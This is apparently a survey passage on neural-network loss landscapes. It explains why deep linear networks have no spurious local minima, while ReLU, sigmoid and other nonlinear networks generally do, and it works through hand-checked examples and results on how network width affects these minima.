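This flatness slows training. If all the weights start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, gradient descent needs about 40 steps to bring every weight to 0.5 on the two-weight loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², and almost 1,000 on the three-weight loss. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that the known guarantees of fast escape from saddles apply only to strict saddles. They also point out that deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, none of which is hard to learn. The theorem therefore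 cannot explain why gradient descent learns some nonlinear targets but fails on others, such as parity (whether an odd number of selected inputs equal 1).

Later proofs needed weaker conditions on the data. Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, dropped the assumption of distinct eigenvalues and required only that X and Y have full row rank. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) contains a proof for squared error with no conditions.

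### Why the factors do not trap descent

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, gave a short proof that deep linear networks have no spurious local minima for any convex, differentiable loss and any data. The proof requires that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

Take one hidden layer, and write A = W₂W₁ for the product and f(A) for the loss as a function of the product. Let G be the gradient of f at A, a matrix with one slope for each entry of A. The slopes of the loss with respect to W₂ are then GW₁ᵀ, and those with respect to W₁ are W₂ᵀG. Suppose that (W₁, W₂) is a local minimum, so both are zero, and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. (If it is only as wide as the output, the same argument works with all the matrices transposed.)

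If the columns of W₁ are independent, there is a matrix V with VW₁ = I. The product can then move from A to any nearby matrix A + D through a change of W₂ alone, because

(W₂ + DV)W₁ = A + D,

and a small D needs only a small change DV. If some small change of the product lowered f, a small change of W₂ would lower the loss, and (W₁, W₂) would not be a local minimum. So A is a local minimum of f, and since f is convex, A is a global minimum.

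If the columns of W₁ are dependent, some products near A may be out of reach in this way. But then the rank of W₁ is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, so there is a vector u of length one with uᵀW₁ = 0. Choose any vector z with one entry per output, and replace W₂ by W₂ + δzuᵀ for a small number δ. The added term vanishes when multiplied by W₁, so the product and the loss stay the same. The new setting is also a local minimum, because every setting close enough to it is also close to the old one and so has no lower loss. Its slopes with respect to W₁ must therefore be zero:

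(W₂ + δzuᵀ)ᵀG = 0.

Subtracting W₂ᵀG = 0 leaves δu(zᵀG) = 0, so zᵀG = 0. This holds for every z, so G = 0 and A is again a global minimum of f.

In the two-weight network, the same step explains why the origin is not a local minimum. Raising w₂ from 0 to 0.1 while w₁ stays at 0 leaves the prediction and the loss unchanged, but the slope with respect to w₁ is now −0.1, so increasing w₁ lowers the loss. For deeper networks, Laurent and von Brecht find the first partial product Wⱼ⋯W₁ with linearly dependent columns, then add a term like δzuᵀ to each later matrix. They then remove these matrices from the gradient equation one at a time until only G = 0 is left.

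With a bottleneck of width p, the product has rank at most p, so the network may be unable to form A + D. Lu and Kawaguchi handled this case for squared error by comparing the deep network with a single matrix R of rank at most p. They proved that small changes to the weights can turn any local minimum of the deep network into another with the same loss and a product of rank exactly p. Near such a point, small changes to the factors can produce any small change to the product that keeps its rank at most p. The product is therefore a local minimum among matrices of rank at most p. For squared error, all such minima are global because, by Baldi and Hornik's tilting argument, turning a kept direction towards a better discarded one lowers the loss anywhere else.

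### A test for every critical point

Laurent and von Brecht's theorem concerns local minima. *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) also classifies the other critical points, again for networks without a bottleneck. Its Theorem 4 allows f to be any differentiable function of the product of the weight matrices, convex or not. Suppose the weights are at a critical point of the deep network's loss. Let A be their product, and let G again be the gradient of f at A.

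- If G is not zero, the weights are at a saddle.
- If G is zero and A is a local minimum of f, the weights are at a local minimum. The same is true of local maxima. The weights are at a global minimum or maximum exactly when A is one.
- If G is zero and A is a saddle of f, the weights can be at any kind of critical point. But suppose there is a layer for which the product of all later matrices has full row rank and the product of all earlier ones has full column rank. Then the weights and A are always at the same kind of point.

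Laurent and von Brecht give an example in which depth creates a spurious minimum when f is not convex. The network has one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, and its weights multiply to give a product (x, y), with f(x, y) = x² − y². The origin is a saddle of f. When the first weight is 0 and the output weights are (1, 0), the product is at the origin, and small changes to the weights give only products in which y is much smaller than x in absolute value. f therefore never drops below 0 near these weights, so they are a local minimum. This minimum is spurious because f has no lower bound, and it exists only because the network has two layers.

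Corollary 5 of Yun and colleagues covers the usual case, in which every critical point of f is a global minimum, as it is for any convex, differentiable f. Every critical point of the deep network's loss is then a global minimum or a saddle, and G determines which. For the three-weight network, f(r) = ½(r − 1)² has slope −1 at r = 0, so we can conclude that the origin is a saddle without computing third derivatives.

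### From linear networks to ReLU networks

Kawaguchi inferred from the theorem on deep linear networks that bad local minima arise in a deep nonlinear network "only as an effect of adding nonlinear activations". The inference is sound where the theorem applies, because the same layers without activations have no spurious minima, so any that appear depend on the activation. But it does not establish how often activations create these minima or how high their loss is.

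In the same paper, Kawaguchi extended the four statements to ReLU networks. The extension uses Choromanska and colleagues' path formula but only two of their seven assumptions, that every switch is on with the same probability ρ and that it is independent of the inputs and the weights. Dividing the output by ρ and averaging over the switches gives exactly the prediction of the linear network. Because the averaging happens before the predictions are compared with the targets, the randomness of the switches doesn't affect the loss. The four statements then follow from the linear theorem.

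In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine every switch. The two-weight ReLU network has a half-plane of spurious minima because the sign of w₁ controls the switch. Kawaguchi's independence assumption removes this dependence, reducing the network to the linear one, which has no spurious minima.

Kawaguchi acknowledged that the theory did not yet apply directly to practice. Yun and colleagues later proved that ordinary ReLU networks have spurious minima on almost all data sets, so Kawaguchi's extension of the linear result to nonlinear networks cannot hold for actual ReLU activations.

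### Where the linear guarantee fails

Some linear networks have spurious minima. If a network with activations has a spurious minimum that the linear network also has, the activations did not cause it.

One exception needs both a bottleneck and a loss other than squared error. Trager and colleagues proved that, for a convex and differentiable loss f, the deep network has spurious minima only if f has them on the set of matrices that the network can form. (They reserve "spurious" for critical points that come from the factorisation and not from this set.) Without a bottleneck, the set contains all matrices of the right size, and a convex function has no spurious minima there. With a bottleneck, it contains only the matrices of rank at most p. This set is curved, and a convex function on a curved set can have several local minima. Trager and colleagues illustrate this with the distance from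 a fixed point to a curve. For a circle, the distance has a single minimum unless the point is the centre, but for an ellipse it can have two if the point lies near the middle. Squared error on low-rank matrices behaves like the distance to a circle, but even a slight change to the loss can make it behave like the distance to an ellipse.

The network with one hidden neuron, X = I and Y = diag(3, 1) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Under squared error, the product diag(0, 1) is a saddle with loss 4.5, and diag(3, 0) is the global minimum with loss 0.5. Now give errors four times the weight on outputs whose target is 0. If the product has entries m₁₁, m₁₂, m₂₁ and m₂₂, the loss becomes

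½[(m₁₁ − 3)² + (m₂₂ − 1)² + 4m₁₂² + 4m₂₁²].

The loss at both products is unchanged. The product diag(0, 1) comes from input weights (0, 1) and output weights (0, 1). Changing these to (s, 1) and (t, 1), for small s and t, makes the first entry of the product st, which lowers the loss by about 3st. It also makes the two off-diagonal entries s and t, which raises the loss by 2(s² + t²). This increase is at least 4st when s and t have the same sign, so the loss rises overall. For s = t = 0.1 it goes from 4.5 to 4.510, whereas with plain squared error it falls to 4.480. The loss still rises if the other two weights also change slightly, so diag(0, 1) is now a spurious minimum. A second hidden neuron would remove it, since the network would then have no bottleneck and Laurent and von Brecht's theorem would apply.

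Trager and colleagues tested how common spurious local minima are. They drew 2,000 random quadratic losses on 3 × 3 matrices of rank one, each of which mixed the errors of all nine entries, and counted the local minima by computer algebra. Of these losses, 1,403 had between two and four local minima. Ordinary squared error almost always has one.

Many networks avoid this exception because they have no bottleneck. A network with a single output never has one. Laurent and von Brecht point out that a classifier has none either if each hidden layer has more neurons than there are classes. Networks designed to compress their input, such as autoencoders, do have a bottleneck.

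A loss with a corner can create spurious minima even without a bottleneck. Laurent and von Brecht again use one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, and apart from a constant their loss is

|x| + max(0, 1 − y).

This function is convex, and its minimum value is 0, reached where x = 0 and y is at least 1. When the first weight is 0 and the output weights are (1, 0), the loss is 1. Nearby settings again give only products in which |y| is much smaller than |x|, so the increase in |x| raises the loss more than y can lower it, and the setting is a spurious minimum. The proof fails here because f has no gradient at x = 0.

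Weight decay can also create spurious minima, even with squared error and no bottleneck. It is a common addition to the loss, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With a coefficient of 0.05, the three-weight loss becomes

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² + 0.05(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²).

The loss is 0.5 at the origin and 0.15 at (1, 1, 1), yet the origin is a strict local minimum. Moving a distance r away from it adds 0.05r² to the penalty and lowers the squared error by at most r³/5.2, the largest possible value of the product w₁w₂w₃. The loss is therefore higher than at the origin for any nonzero r below 0.26. At (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), for example, it is 0.5005.

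Any positive penalty coefficient makes the origin a local minimum of the three-weight network, because near the origin the penalty grows with the square of the distance while the squared error falls at most with its cube. A smaller coefficient shrinks the region that traps training. In the two-weight network, both the squared error and the penalty change with the square of the distance, and with a coefficient of 0.05 the origin stays a strict saddle. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.491. In deeper networks, a slight penalty is therefore enough to turn the non-strict saddle at the origin into a local minimum.

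According to *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018), almost all the results on deep linear networks assume no weight decay. With weight decay, a deep ReLU network and the linear network with the same layers can therefore both have a spurious minimum at the origin.

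## ReLU networks, 2016 to 2024: a spurious minimum for almost every data set

In 2016, the year Kawaguchi proved that deep linear networks have no spurious minima, *Local minima in training of neural networks* presented small data sets on which ReLU and sigmoid networks do have them. The paper was partly meant to help identify which data sets a proof that training succeeds must exclude. Two years later, Yun and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, such a proof would have to exclude almost all data sets.

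### Small data sets that trap ReLU networks

The simplest ReLU example in the 2016 paper has one input, one hidden neuron and five training points: (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The network predicts v · max(0, wx + b) + c, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. With w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the prediction is max(0, x − 3). It fits the first three points exactly and misses the other two by 3 each, so the loss is 18. Changing w to −7 and b to −4 makes the network fit the last point and output 0 on the rest, which lowers the loss to 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14.

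No small change to the parameters brings the loss below 18. The neuron is off at x = 1 and x = −1, so only c affects the predictions there, and c = 0 is already the best compromise between targets of −3 and 3. The network fits the other three points exactly. To reach the better fit, the neuron would have to become active on the left instead of the right, and the loss rises as soon as the fit on the right gets worse. The trapped network still has a lower loss than the best straight line through the five points, which has a loss of 21.2.

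Spurious minima also occur where every neuron is doing useful work. The paper's second data set consists of (−1, 5), (0, 0), (1, −1), (10, −3), (11, −4) and (12, −5). Two hidden neurons fit it perfectly with

max(0, 1 − 5x) − max(0, x − 8) − 1,

but there is a spurious minimum with loss 8/3 at

max(0, 13/3 − 3x) − max(0, x − 10) − 3.

In the second network, the first neuron is active at all three points on the left, so it can only fit a straight line to them, and it already fits the best one. The network that fits the data perfectly has its corner between x = 0 and x = 1. A third data set needs three neurons, and the loss depends on how they are split between the left and right groups of points. With one neuron on the left group and two on the right, training can stop at a loss of 2/3, while having two on the left and one on the right allows a loss of 1/6.

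The same paper has a theorem for ReLU networks of any depth. Make the biases of one layer so negative that all its neurons are off on all the examples. The network then outputs a constant, and if this constant is the mean of the targets, no small change lowers the loss. To show that such a minimum is spurious, the proof picks an input whose average target differs from the overall mean, and measures the other inputs by their position t along some direction, with the chosen input at t = 0 and all others beyond ±2. Three neurons can compute

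max(0, t + 1) − 2 max(0, t) + max(0, t − 1),

which is 1 at t = 0 and 0 beyond ±1. The network can therefore fit the chosen input separately and lower the loss. This already gives ReLU networks a spurious minimum on practically any regression data, but only by way of dead neurons, which a leaky ReLU does not have.

Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Critical Points of Neural Networks*, explained where the minima of a single ReLU neuron come from. They divided the weight space into regions according to which examples activate the neuron. Within each region, the network behaves like a linear network trained on the active examples alone, and the inactive examples add a constant to the loss. Their example has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets (2, 0) and (0, 1), and no biases.

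| Examples that activate the neuron | Lowest loss in the region | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| first only | ½ | global minimum |
| second only | 2 | spurious minimum |
| neither | 5/2 | plateau |

Input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (0, 1) give the spurious minimum. A linear network with one hidden neuron has only a saddle at that loss, and Baldi and Hornik's tilt lowers the loss from there. The ReLU neuron outputs zero on the first example, so the tilt doesn't lower the loss.

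### Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie's theorem

These examples left open whether only unusual data cause trouble. Theorem 1 of Yun and colleagues concerns a network with one hidden layer, biases and squared error, under four conditions:

1. The network has one output, and no linear model fits the training data exactly.
2. The training inputs are all different.
3. The activation h has slope s₊ > 0 for positive z and a different slope s₋ ≥ 0 for negative z. This includes ReLU and leaky ReLU.
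4. The hidden layer has at least two neurons.

The loss then has infinitely many spurious minima, all with the same loss as the best linear model. With d inputs and more than d + 1 examples, random targets satisfy the first condition with probability one.

The proof first builds a local minimum. Let ȳᵢ be the best linear model's prediction for example i, yᵢ the target, and rᵢ = ȳᵢ − yᵢ the error. Let η be a negative number below all the ȳᵢ. The first hidden neuron receives ȳᵢ − η, which is possible because ȳᵢ is a linear function of the network's input. The other hidden neurons have zero input weights and bias −η. The output weights are 1/s₊ for the first neuron and 0 for the others, and the output bias is η. All hidden neurons receive positive inputs, so the first one outputs s₊(ȳᵢ − η), and the network predicts ȳᵢ.

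After a small enough change to the weights, the hidden inputs are all still positive. On the training data, the network is therefore still a linear model, and its predictions are ȳᵢ + qᵢ, where qᵢ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The errors of a least-squares fit are perpendicular to every function of this kind, so the sum of rᵢqᵢ is zero and the loss becomes

½ Σ rᵢ² + ½ Σ qᵢ².

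This is never below ½ Σ rᵢ², so the point is a local minimum. Multiplying all the hidden weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the output weights by it leaves the predictions unchanged, so there are infinitely many such minima.

The second step finds a setting with lower loss. It uses the identity

h(t) − h(−t) = (s₊ + s₋)t,

which lets two neurons with opposite inputs reproduce the linear fit exactly, this time with their kinks in the middle of the data. Sort the examples by ȳᵢ, choose a number β between two neighbouring values, and add a small number γ to both neurons' inputs:

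β + [h(ȳ − β + γ) − h(β − ȳ + γ)] / (s₊ + s₋).

Let κ = (s₊ − s₋)/(s₊ + s₋). The shift lowers every prediction below the cut by κγ and raises every prediction above it by the same amount. If S is the sum of the errors rᵢ below the cut, the loss changes by −2κγS plus a term in γ². When S is not zero, a small γ of the right sign lowers the loss. In a linear network the two slopes are equal, so κ is zero and the shift leaves the predictions unchanged.

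If the errors cancel within every group of examples with equal ȳᵢ, no cut has a nonzero S. In that case, Yun and colleagues first tilt the linear fit slightly to separate these examples. The tilt raises the loss in proportion to its square, but the shift it makes possible lowers the loss in proportion to the tilt itself, so a small enough tilt reduces the loss overall.

### Three points by hand

The smallest data set with this property and one input has three points, and (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) is a convenient choice. By symmetry the best line is horizontal, at the mean target 2/3, and its loss is

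½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3.

With η = −1, the first step gives the hidden neurons max(0, 0·x + 5/3) and max(0, 0·x + 1), output weights 1 and 0, and output bias −1. The network predicts 5/3 − 1 = 2/3 everywhere. Changing the first neuron's input weight from 0 to 0.1 tilts the line and raises the loss from 0.3333 to 0.3433. Slightly changing the second neuron's input weight or bias has no effect, because its output weight is 0. Any combination of small changes still gives a straight line over the three points, and no line has a loss below 1/3.

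Yet max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x| and fits all three points exactly, so the minimum is spurious.

These data happen to need the tilt from the second step of the proof, because the three values of ȳᵢ are equal. A tilt of 0.1 leads to the network

0.6167 + max(0, 0.025 − 0.1x) − max(0, 0.1x − 0.075),

whose loss is 0.3226. That is a much smaller improvement than the exact fit, but the construction works for any data that meet the conditions.

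The first step doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A network with a thousand hidden neurons could fit any targets at these three points, but the local minimum remains if the additional 998 neurons have input weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 0. Such idle neurons simplify the example but aren't necessary. As Yun and colleagues point out, the network is a linear model on the data wherever all hidden inputs are positive. This region of weight space has positive volume at any width, and every local minimum inside it is spurious. All of these minima are flat, and in the three-point network the idle neuron's input weights can even change without affecting the loss until they reach a point from which the loss can decrease. Results that rule out only strict minima in wide networks are therefore compatible with the theorem.

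### An almost linear activation

The theorem does not require the two slopes to differ by much. Take slope 1 + ε for positive z and slope 1 for negative z, so that

h(z) = z + ε max(0, z).

For ε = 0.01, the graph is hard to tell from a straight line. The spurious minimum from the three-point example barely moves. Its first output weight becomes 1/(1 + ε) instead of 1, and its loss is still 1/3. The exact fit uses

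h(x) + h(−x) = ε|x|,

so its output weights must be 1/ε, which is 100 here. Splitting the factor evenly between input and output weights reduces them to 1/√ε, or 10, but they still grow without limit as ε shrinks. With weights of bounded size, the network differs from a linear model by at most a multiple of ε, so its loss cannot fall far below 1/3.

The same point is a global minimum at ε = 0 and a spurious minimum for any positive ε. The change is abrupt only because the definition compares the point with all other parameter settings, however distant. Within any fixed distance of the origin, the loss surface changes gradually with ε, and the better solution moves off to infinity as ε approaches 0. Yun and colleagues conclude that the absence of spurious minima is a brittle property of linear networks. This is true under the definition, but a nearly linear network with weights of ordinary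 size still behaves nearly like a linear one.

### Sigmoid, tanh and other curved activations

The proof requires the activation to have a straight piece, and the sigmoid and tanh have none. For these, Yun and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a single data set for a network with two hidden neurons. The inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and the targets are 0, 0 and 1. The third input is the midpoint of the other two, so the best linear model predicts 1/3 for all three and has loss 1/3. With t = x₁ − x₂, the targets are 1 − |t|, which is the three-point example upside down.

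For the sigmoid, suppose both hidden neurons have input weights (−1, −1) and no bias. Their weighted input is then −1 for all three examples, and σ(−1) is 0.269, so output weights of 0.62 give the prediction 1/3. The errors are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, so to lower the loss, the third prediction would have to rise above the average of the other two. But the third example is the midpoint of the other two, so its weighted input is always the average of theirs. Near −1 the sigmoid curves upwards, so each neuron's output for the third example is at most the average of its outputs for the other two. Because the output weights are positive, the same is true of the network's predictions. No small change can lower the loss, so this is a local minimum.

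The network can still fit the data exactly. The difference

σ(4t + 2) − σ(4t − 2)

is a bump that equals 0.762 at the third input and 0.117 at the other two, and an output scale and bias turn these values into 1 and 0.

Yun and colleagues' general conditions on the activation require only suitable slopes and curvatures at a few points. Sigmoid, tanh, arctan, the quadratic, and two smoothed relatives of ReLU, ELU and SELU, all satisfy them, and a separate argument covers ReLU itself. The network can fit these data exactly, so the minimum is not due to a lack of capacity. But this is only one data set for each activation, chosen for its symmetry, so it gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

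*Local minima in training of neural networks* gives a less symmetric example for two hidden sigmoid neurons, a sigmoid output and the cross-entropy loss. At one finite setting of the nine weights and biases, the loss on ten points is 0.578 and the network classifies four of them correctly. All nine curvatures are positive there, the smallest about 0.0008, so the minimum is strict. Another setting has loss 0.382 and classifies eight correctly. The example was hard to find because gradient descent kept escaping on data sets that the researchers designed to trap it. They then fixed the weights and ran gradient descent on the positions of the data points until the gradient vanished. They conjecture that no set of nine points traps this network.

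### Deeper networks and other losses

*Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) extended the theorem to any depth, any number of outputs and any piecewise linear activation other than a single straight line. The inputs must again be distinct, and no linear model may fit the data. Every hidden layer must be wider than the output layer, and the activation must have a corner where the slopes on the two sides do not add up to zero. This last condition excludes |z|, but it is unnecessary if the layers are slightly wider. The loss can be any continuously differentiable function whose slope is zero only when the prediction equals the target.

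He and colleagues begin their proof with one hidden layer and an activation with two pieces. For deeper networks, they choose the biases so that all examples pass through the same straight piece in each layer. In the three-point example, a second hidden layer could pass on the value 5/3 unchanged. If the straight pieces have finite length, they shrink the hidden values to fit into one piece, and later layers scale the values back up.

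They also described the loss between the corners. The on/off patterns of the neurons on the examples divide the weight space into cells. For one hidden layer, each neuron has a fixed slope on each example within a cell, so the predictions are linear in the products of each neuron's output weight with its input weights. A convex loss is then convex in these products. He and colleagues proved that all local minima inside a cell have the same loss, which is the lowest in that cell. With one input and three different points, a neuron with a bias has six on/off patterns. Two neurons have 36 combinations, so minima inside cells can have at most 36 different losses. A linear network has just one cell. (The five-point minimum with loss 18 lies on a boundary between cells, because the neuron's corner is exactly at x = 3, so this count does not include it.)

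For a strictly convex loss, a path of constant loss connects any two minima in the same cell. He and colleagues suggest that this explains mode connectivity, the observation that low-loss paths link the minima found by separate training runs. But the theorem covers only minima in the same cell, and separate runs will usually end in different cells.

### Which targets cause spurious minima

Christof held the inputs fixed and studied which lists of targets create spurious minima under squared error. Suppose every activation has a straight piece, there are more than d + 1 examples, and every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Then the lists with spurious minima include an open cone, so a list in the cone still has a spurious minimum after a small enough change to its targets, or after all of them are multiplied by the same positive number. If the network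 can fit every list exactly, the cone is dense, meaning that every list of targets has members of the cone arbitrarily close to it.

Scaling up the targets can also make the spurious minima arbitrarily bad. In the three-point example, targets of 10, 0 and 10 raise the loss at the spurious minimum from 1/3 to 33.3, while the global minimum stays at 0. This partly reflects the units of the targets, but Christof also proved a version relative to the size of the best fit.

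Christof fixed the weights and looked for targets that make them a critical point. Suppose the network is underparameterised, meaning it has fewer parameters than there are target values. Each parameter has a list of slopes, which give the rate at which each prediction changes with that parameter. Since there are fewer lists than target values, some nonzero list of errors is perpendicular to all of them. If the targets are chosen so that the network makes exactly these errors, the gradient is zero. Christof proved that, for every setting of the weights at which the network is differentiable, uncountably many lists of targets make that setting a saddle or a spurious minimum.

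Adding a weight penalty does not always remove spurious minima. Christof proved that, with twice differentiable activations and enough examples, uncountably many combinations of targets and penalty strength give arbitrarily bad spurious minima. The theorem does not determine whether a particular penalty helps on a particular data set.

### Any activation with a straight piece

The hard part of these proofs is showing that a local minimum is spurious. Christof noted that two papers on deep networks had avoided this step. Goldblum and colleagues offered numerical evidence, and Ding, Li and Sun assumed that the network could fit the data exactly. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, found a short argument based on the universal approximation theorem, by which sums of enough neurons with a continuous, non-polynomial activation can approximate any continuous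 function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

With one hidden layer and squared error, some neuron has outputs that are not perpendicular to the list of errors from the best linear fit. Otherwise, all sums of neurons would be perpendicular to the errors too. Such sums can approximate any list of values on the examples, so the errors would be perpendicular to themselves and therefore zero, but the linear model does not fit the data exactly. A network can therefore get a lower loss than the linear fit by using one hidden neuron to produce that fit on its straight piece and adding the non-perpendicular neuron with a small output weight of the right sign.

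On the three points, the errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The neuron max(0, x) can lower the loss without any sorting, cutting or tilting, because its outputs, 0, 0 and 1, are not perpendicular to the errors. Adding it with output weight 1/3 changes the predictions to 2/3, 2/3 and 1 and lowers the loss from 0.333 to 0.278.

Christof and Kowalczyk proved two theorems for one-output networks of any depth. In the table, m is the number of weights and biases, and d is the number of inputs.

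| | Sloping straight piece | Constant piece |
|---|---|---|
| Where the activation needs it | every hidden layer | one hidden layer |
| Width of hidden layers | at least 2 | any |
| Targets | not a linear function of the input | not constant |
| Loss at the spurious minima | that of the best linear model | that of the best constant |
| Dimension of the set of minima | at least m − d − 1 | at least m − 1 |

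A ReLU has both kinds of piece, so both columns apply to it. The dimensions come from counting equations. The three-point network has seven parameters: two input weights w₁ and w₂, two hidden biases b₁ and b₂, two output weights v₁ and v₂, and an output bias c. When both neurons are on at all three points, the best line requires only

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 0 and v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + c = 2/3.

Two equations in seven unknowns leave a five-dimensional set, which matches 7 − 1 − 1. When both neurons are dead, the only equation is c = 2/3, so the set is six-dimensional.

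The theorems require the activation to be continuous and not a polynomial. Among continuous activations with a straight piece, this excludes only straight lines, for which Kawaguchi proved that there are no spurious minima. So a continuous activation with a straight piece is either linear or creates spurious minima for all targets that a linear model cannot fit. The loss can be very general, but a best linear or constant fit must exist. Cross-entropy on linearly separable classes has no best linear fit, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss.

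The result also holds when the inputs fill a bounded region, so it applies to the population loss as well as to a finite training set. It does not cover Gaussian inputs, the case that Safran and Shamir studied. The construction needs ReLU neurons that stay on for every input, and because Gaussian inputs are unbounded, no neuron with nonzero input weights can do that.

### Existence and training

These theorems don't give the size of any basin, the set of starting weights from which training ends in a given minimum. A set of minima of dimension m − d − 1 still has zero volume in weight space, and the basin around it may be large or small. Part of the basin is easy to identify for dead networks, because a network that starts with a whole layer dead can do no better than the best constant. The theorems identify no such region for the minima at the level of the best linear model. Yun and colleagues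 leave open how far spurious minima generally lie above the global minimum and how this gap depends on network size, and He and colleagues leave the volume of these valleys for future work.

A rough calculation suggests that wider networks are less likely to start as linear models on the data. In the three-point example, if each neuron's input weight and bias are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a neuron is on at all three points with probability ¼ and off at all three with probability ¼. The whole network therefore starts as a linear model on the data with probability ¼ if it has two neurons, and about one in a thousand if it has ten. Training can later move the network into or out of the linear region.

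A network whose training loss is lower than the best linear model's is not at any of the minima from these constructions. It may still be at another spurious minimum. The five-point network, for example, had a loss of 18 at its spurious minimum, lower than the best line's 21.2 but higher than the 14 it could have reached.

*Local minima in training of neural networks* also reports a small training experiment on a "flattened XOR" task, with the inputs (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) in one class and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) in the other. The table shows how often networks with one hidden layer solved the task from random starting weights, using gradient descent or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

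| Hidden neurons | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

The failed networks were almost linear near the four points. The paper attributes this to most of the points falling within one linear piece of the ReLU network, which is also how the minima in the theorems arise. But a run can also fail because it trains slowly, and the experiment did not check whether these runs had reached local minima. Failures also depend on the optimizer as well as the loss surface. With four sigmoid neurons, gradient descent always succeeded and Adam almost never did, on the same loss surface.

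## What extra width removes, and what it leaves

The three-point ReLU network keeps its spurious minimum however many hidden neurons it has. A theorem from 1995 incorrectly ruled out spurious minima in sigmoid networks that are wide enough, but most of its argument is sound and explains what width does achieve.

### Independent hidden outputs leave no error

Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning*, studied a network trained on N examples with different inputs. Its single hidden layer has N − 1 sigmoid neurons and a "dummy" neuron that acts as an output bias. They concluded that every critical point above the lowest loss is unstable, meaning that some descents starting arbitrarily close to it move away, and that training therefore has no local minima to get stuck in.

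The argument for wide networks uses the slope of the loss with respect to each output weight. For squared error, this slope is the sum, over the N examples, of the error times the output of the hidden neuron attached to that weight. The output bias counts as the weight on a neuron that always outputs 1. At a critical point all these sums are zero, so the list of N errors is perpendicular to every neuron's list of N outputs. If N of the output lists are linearly independent, only the zero list is perpendicular to all of them, so all the errors are zero and the point is a global minimum.

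This argument holds for any activation, so the three-point ReLU network can illustrate it. With N = 3, two hidden neurons and an output bias, that network has exactly Yu and Chen's width. If its hidden neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), their outputs at x = −1, 0 and 1 are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and the bias gives (1, 1, 1). When the slopes are zero, the first and third errors must be zero and the three errors must add up to zero. The second error is then zero too, so the fit is perfect.

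At the spurious minimum, the output lists are (5/3, 5/3, 5/3), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so all three conditions require only that the errors add up to zero. The errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which satisfy this.

If a layer has at least N sigmoid neurons, the weights that make their outputs dependent form a set of zero volume, so spurious minima can only lie in a set of zero volume. This is not true for ReLU neurons, because all of them can be dead, or all active on every example, throughout a region of positive volume.

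### Which minima the early theorems cover

With 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, a hidden layer with one neuron per example has a million input weights. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, needed only 100 neurons for such data because they used the slopes with respect to the input weights. In a leaky ReLU network with one output, d inputs and m hidden neurons, setting these slopes to zero gives dm conditions on the errors for the N examples. If N of the conditions are independent, every error is zero.

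If every neuron is active on every example, all the neurons contribute the same conditions, so the conditions are not independent. Soudry and Carmon avoided this by multiplying each neuron's output on each example by a separate fixed random factor, an idea borrowed from dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. They proved that if N is at most dm, then for almost all inputs and factors, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero loss.

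The result depends on the random factors. In the three-point network, multiplying the second neuron's output at x = 0 by 1.1 changes its output list at the spurious minimum to (1, 1.1, 1) and the slope with respect to its output weight from 0 to 0.067, so the point is no longer critical. The theorem holds for almost all choices of factors, and an ordinary network, whose factors all equal 1, is one of the exceptions. Yun and colleagues' minima are therefore compatible with the theorem. So is the five-point minimum with loss 18, which lies at a corner of the loss.

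Soudry and Carmon also trained ordinary ReLU networks without the factors, on random data and on MNIST digits. With one hidden layer as wide as the input, the classification error on the training data reached zero once the network had more input weights than training examples. The conditions were independent in all these runs, but sometimes were not in smaller networks, with widths up to about 20.

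Nguyen and Hein's *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2017) covers networks of any depth with smooth increasing activations such as the sigmoid, tanh and softplus (a smoothed ReLU). It cites Yu and Chen's result as established and extends it to deep networks in which one layer has at least N − 1 neurons and the later layers do not widen. A critical point of such a network is a global minimum if two conditions hold. All but the first of the weight matrices after the wide layer must have full rank. The point must also be non-degenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights in that first matrix, alone or together with those of later layers, is invertible.

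They summarised this as "almost all local minima are globally optimal", but non-degeneracy is a severe restriction. If the wide layer has N or more neurons, their outputs and the bias form at least N + 1 lists of N numbers, which are always linearly dependent. Some change to the next layer's weights therefore leaves every prediction the same, whatever the later weights are. The second derivatives along this direction are zero, so every critical point is degenerate. Taken literally, the theorem applies only to a layer with exactly N − 1 neurons.

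Nguyen and Hein could not rule out spurious minima with low-rank weight matrices, but thought such minima implausible. Every neighbourhood of each of these points contains full-rank matrices, which make the network more flexible, and Nguyen and Hein expected this flexibility to allow a lower loss.

### The gap in the 1995 proof

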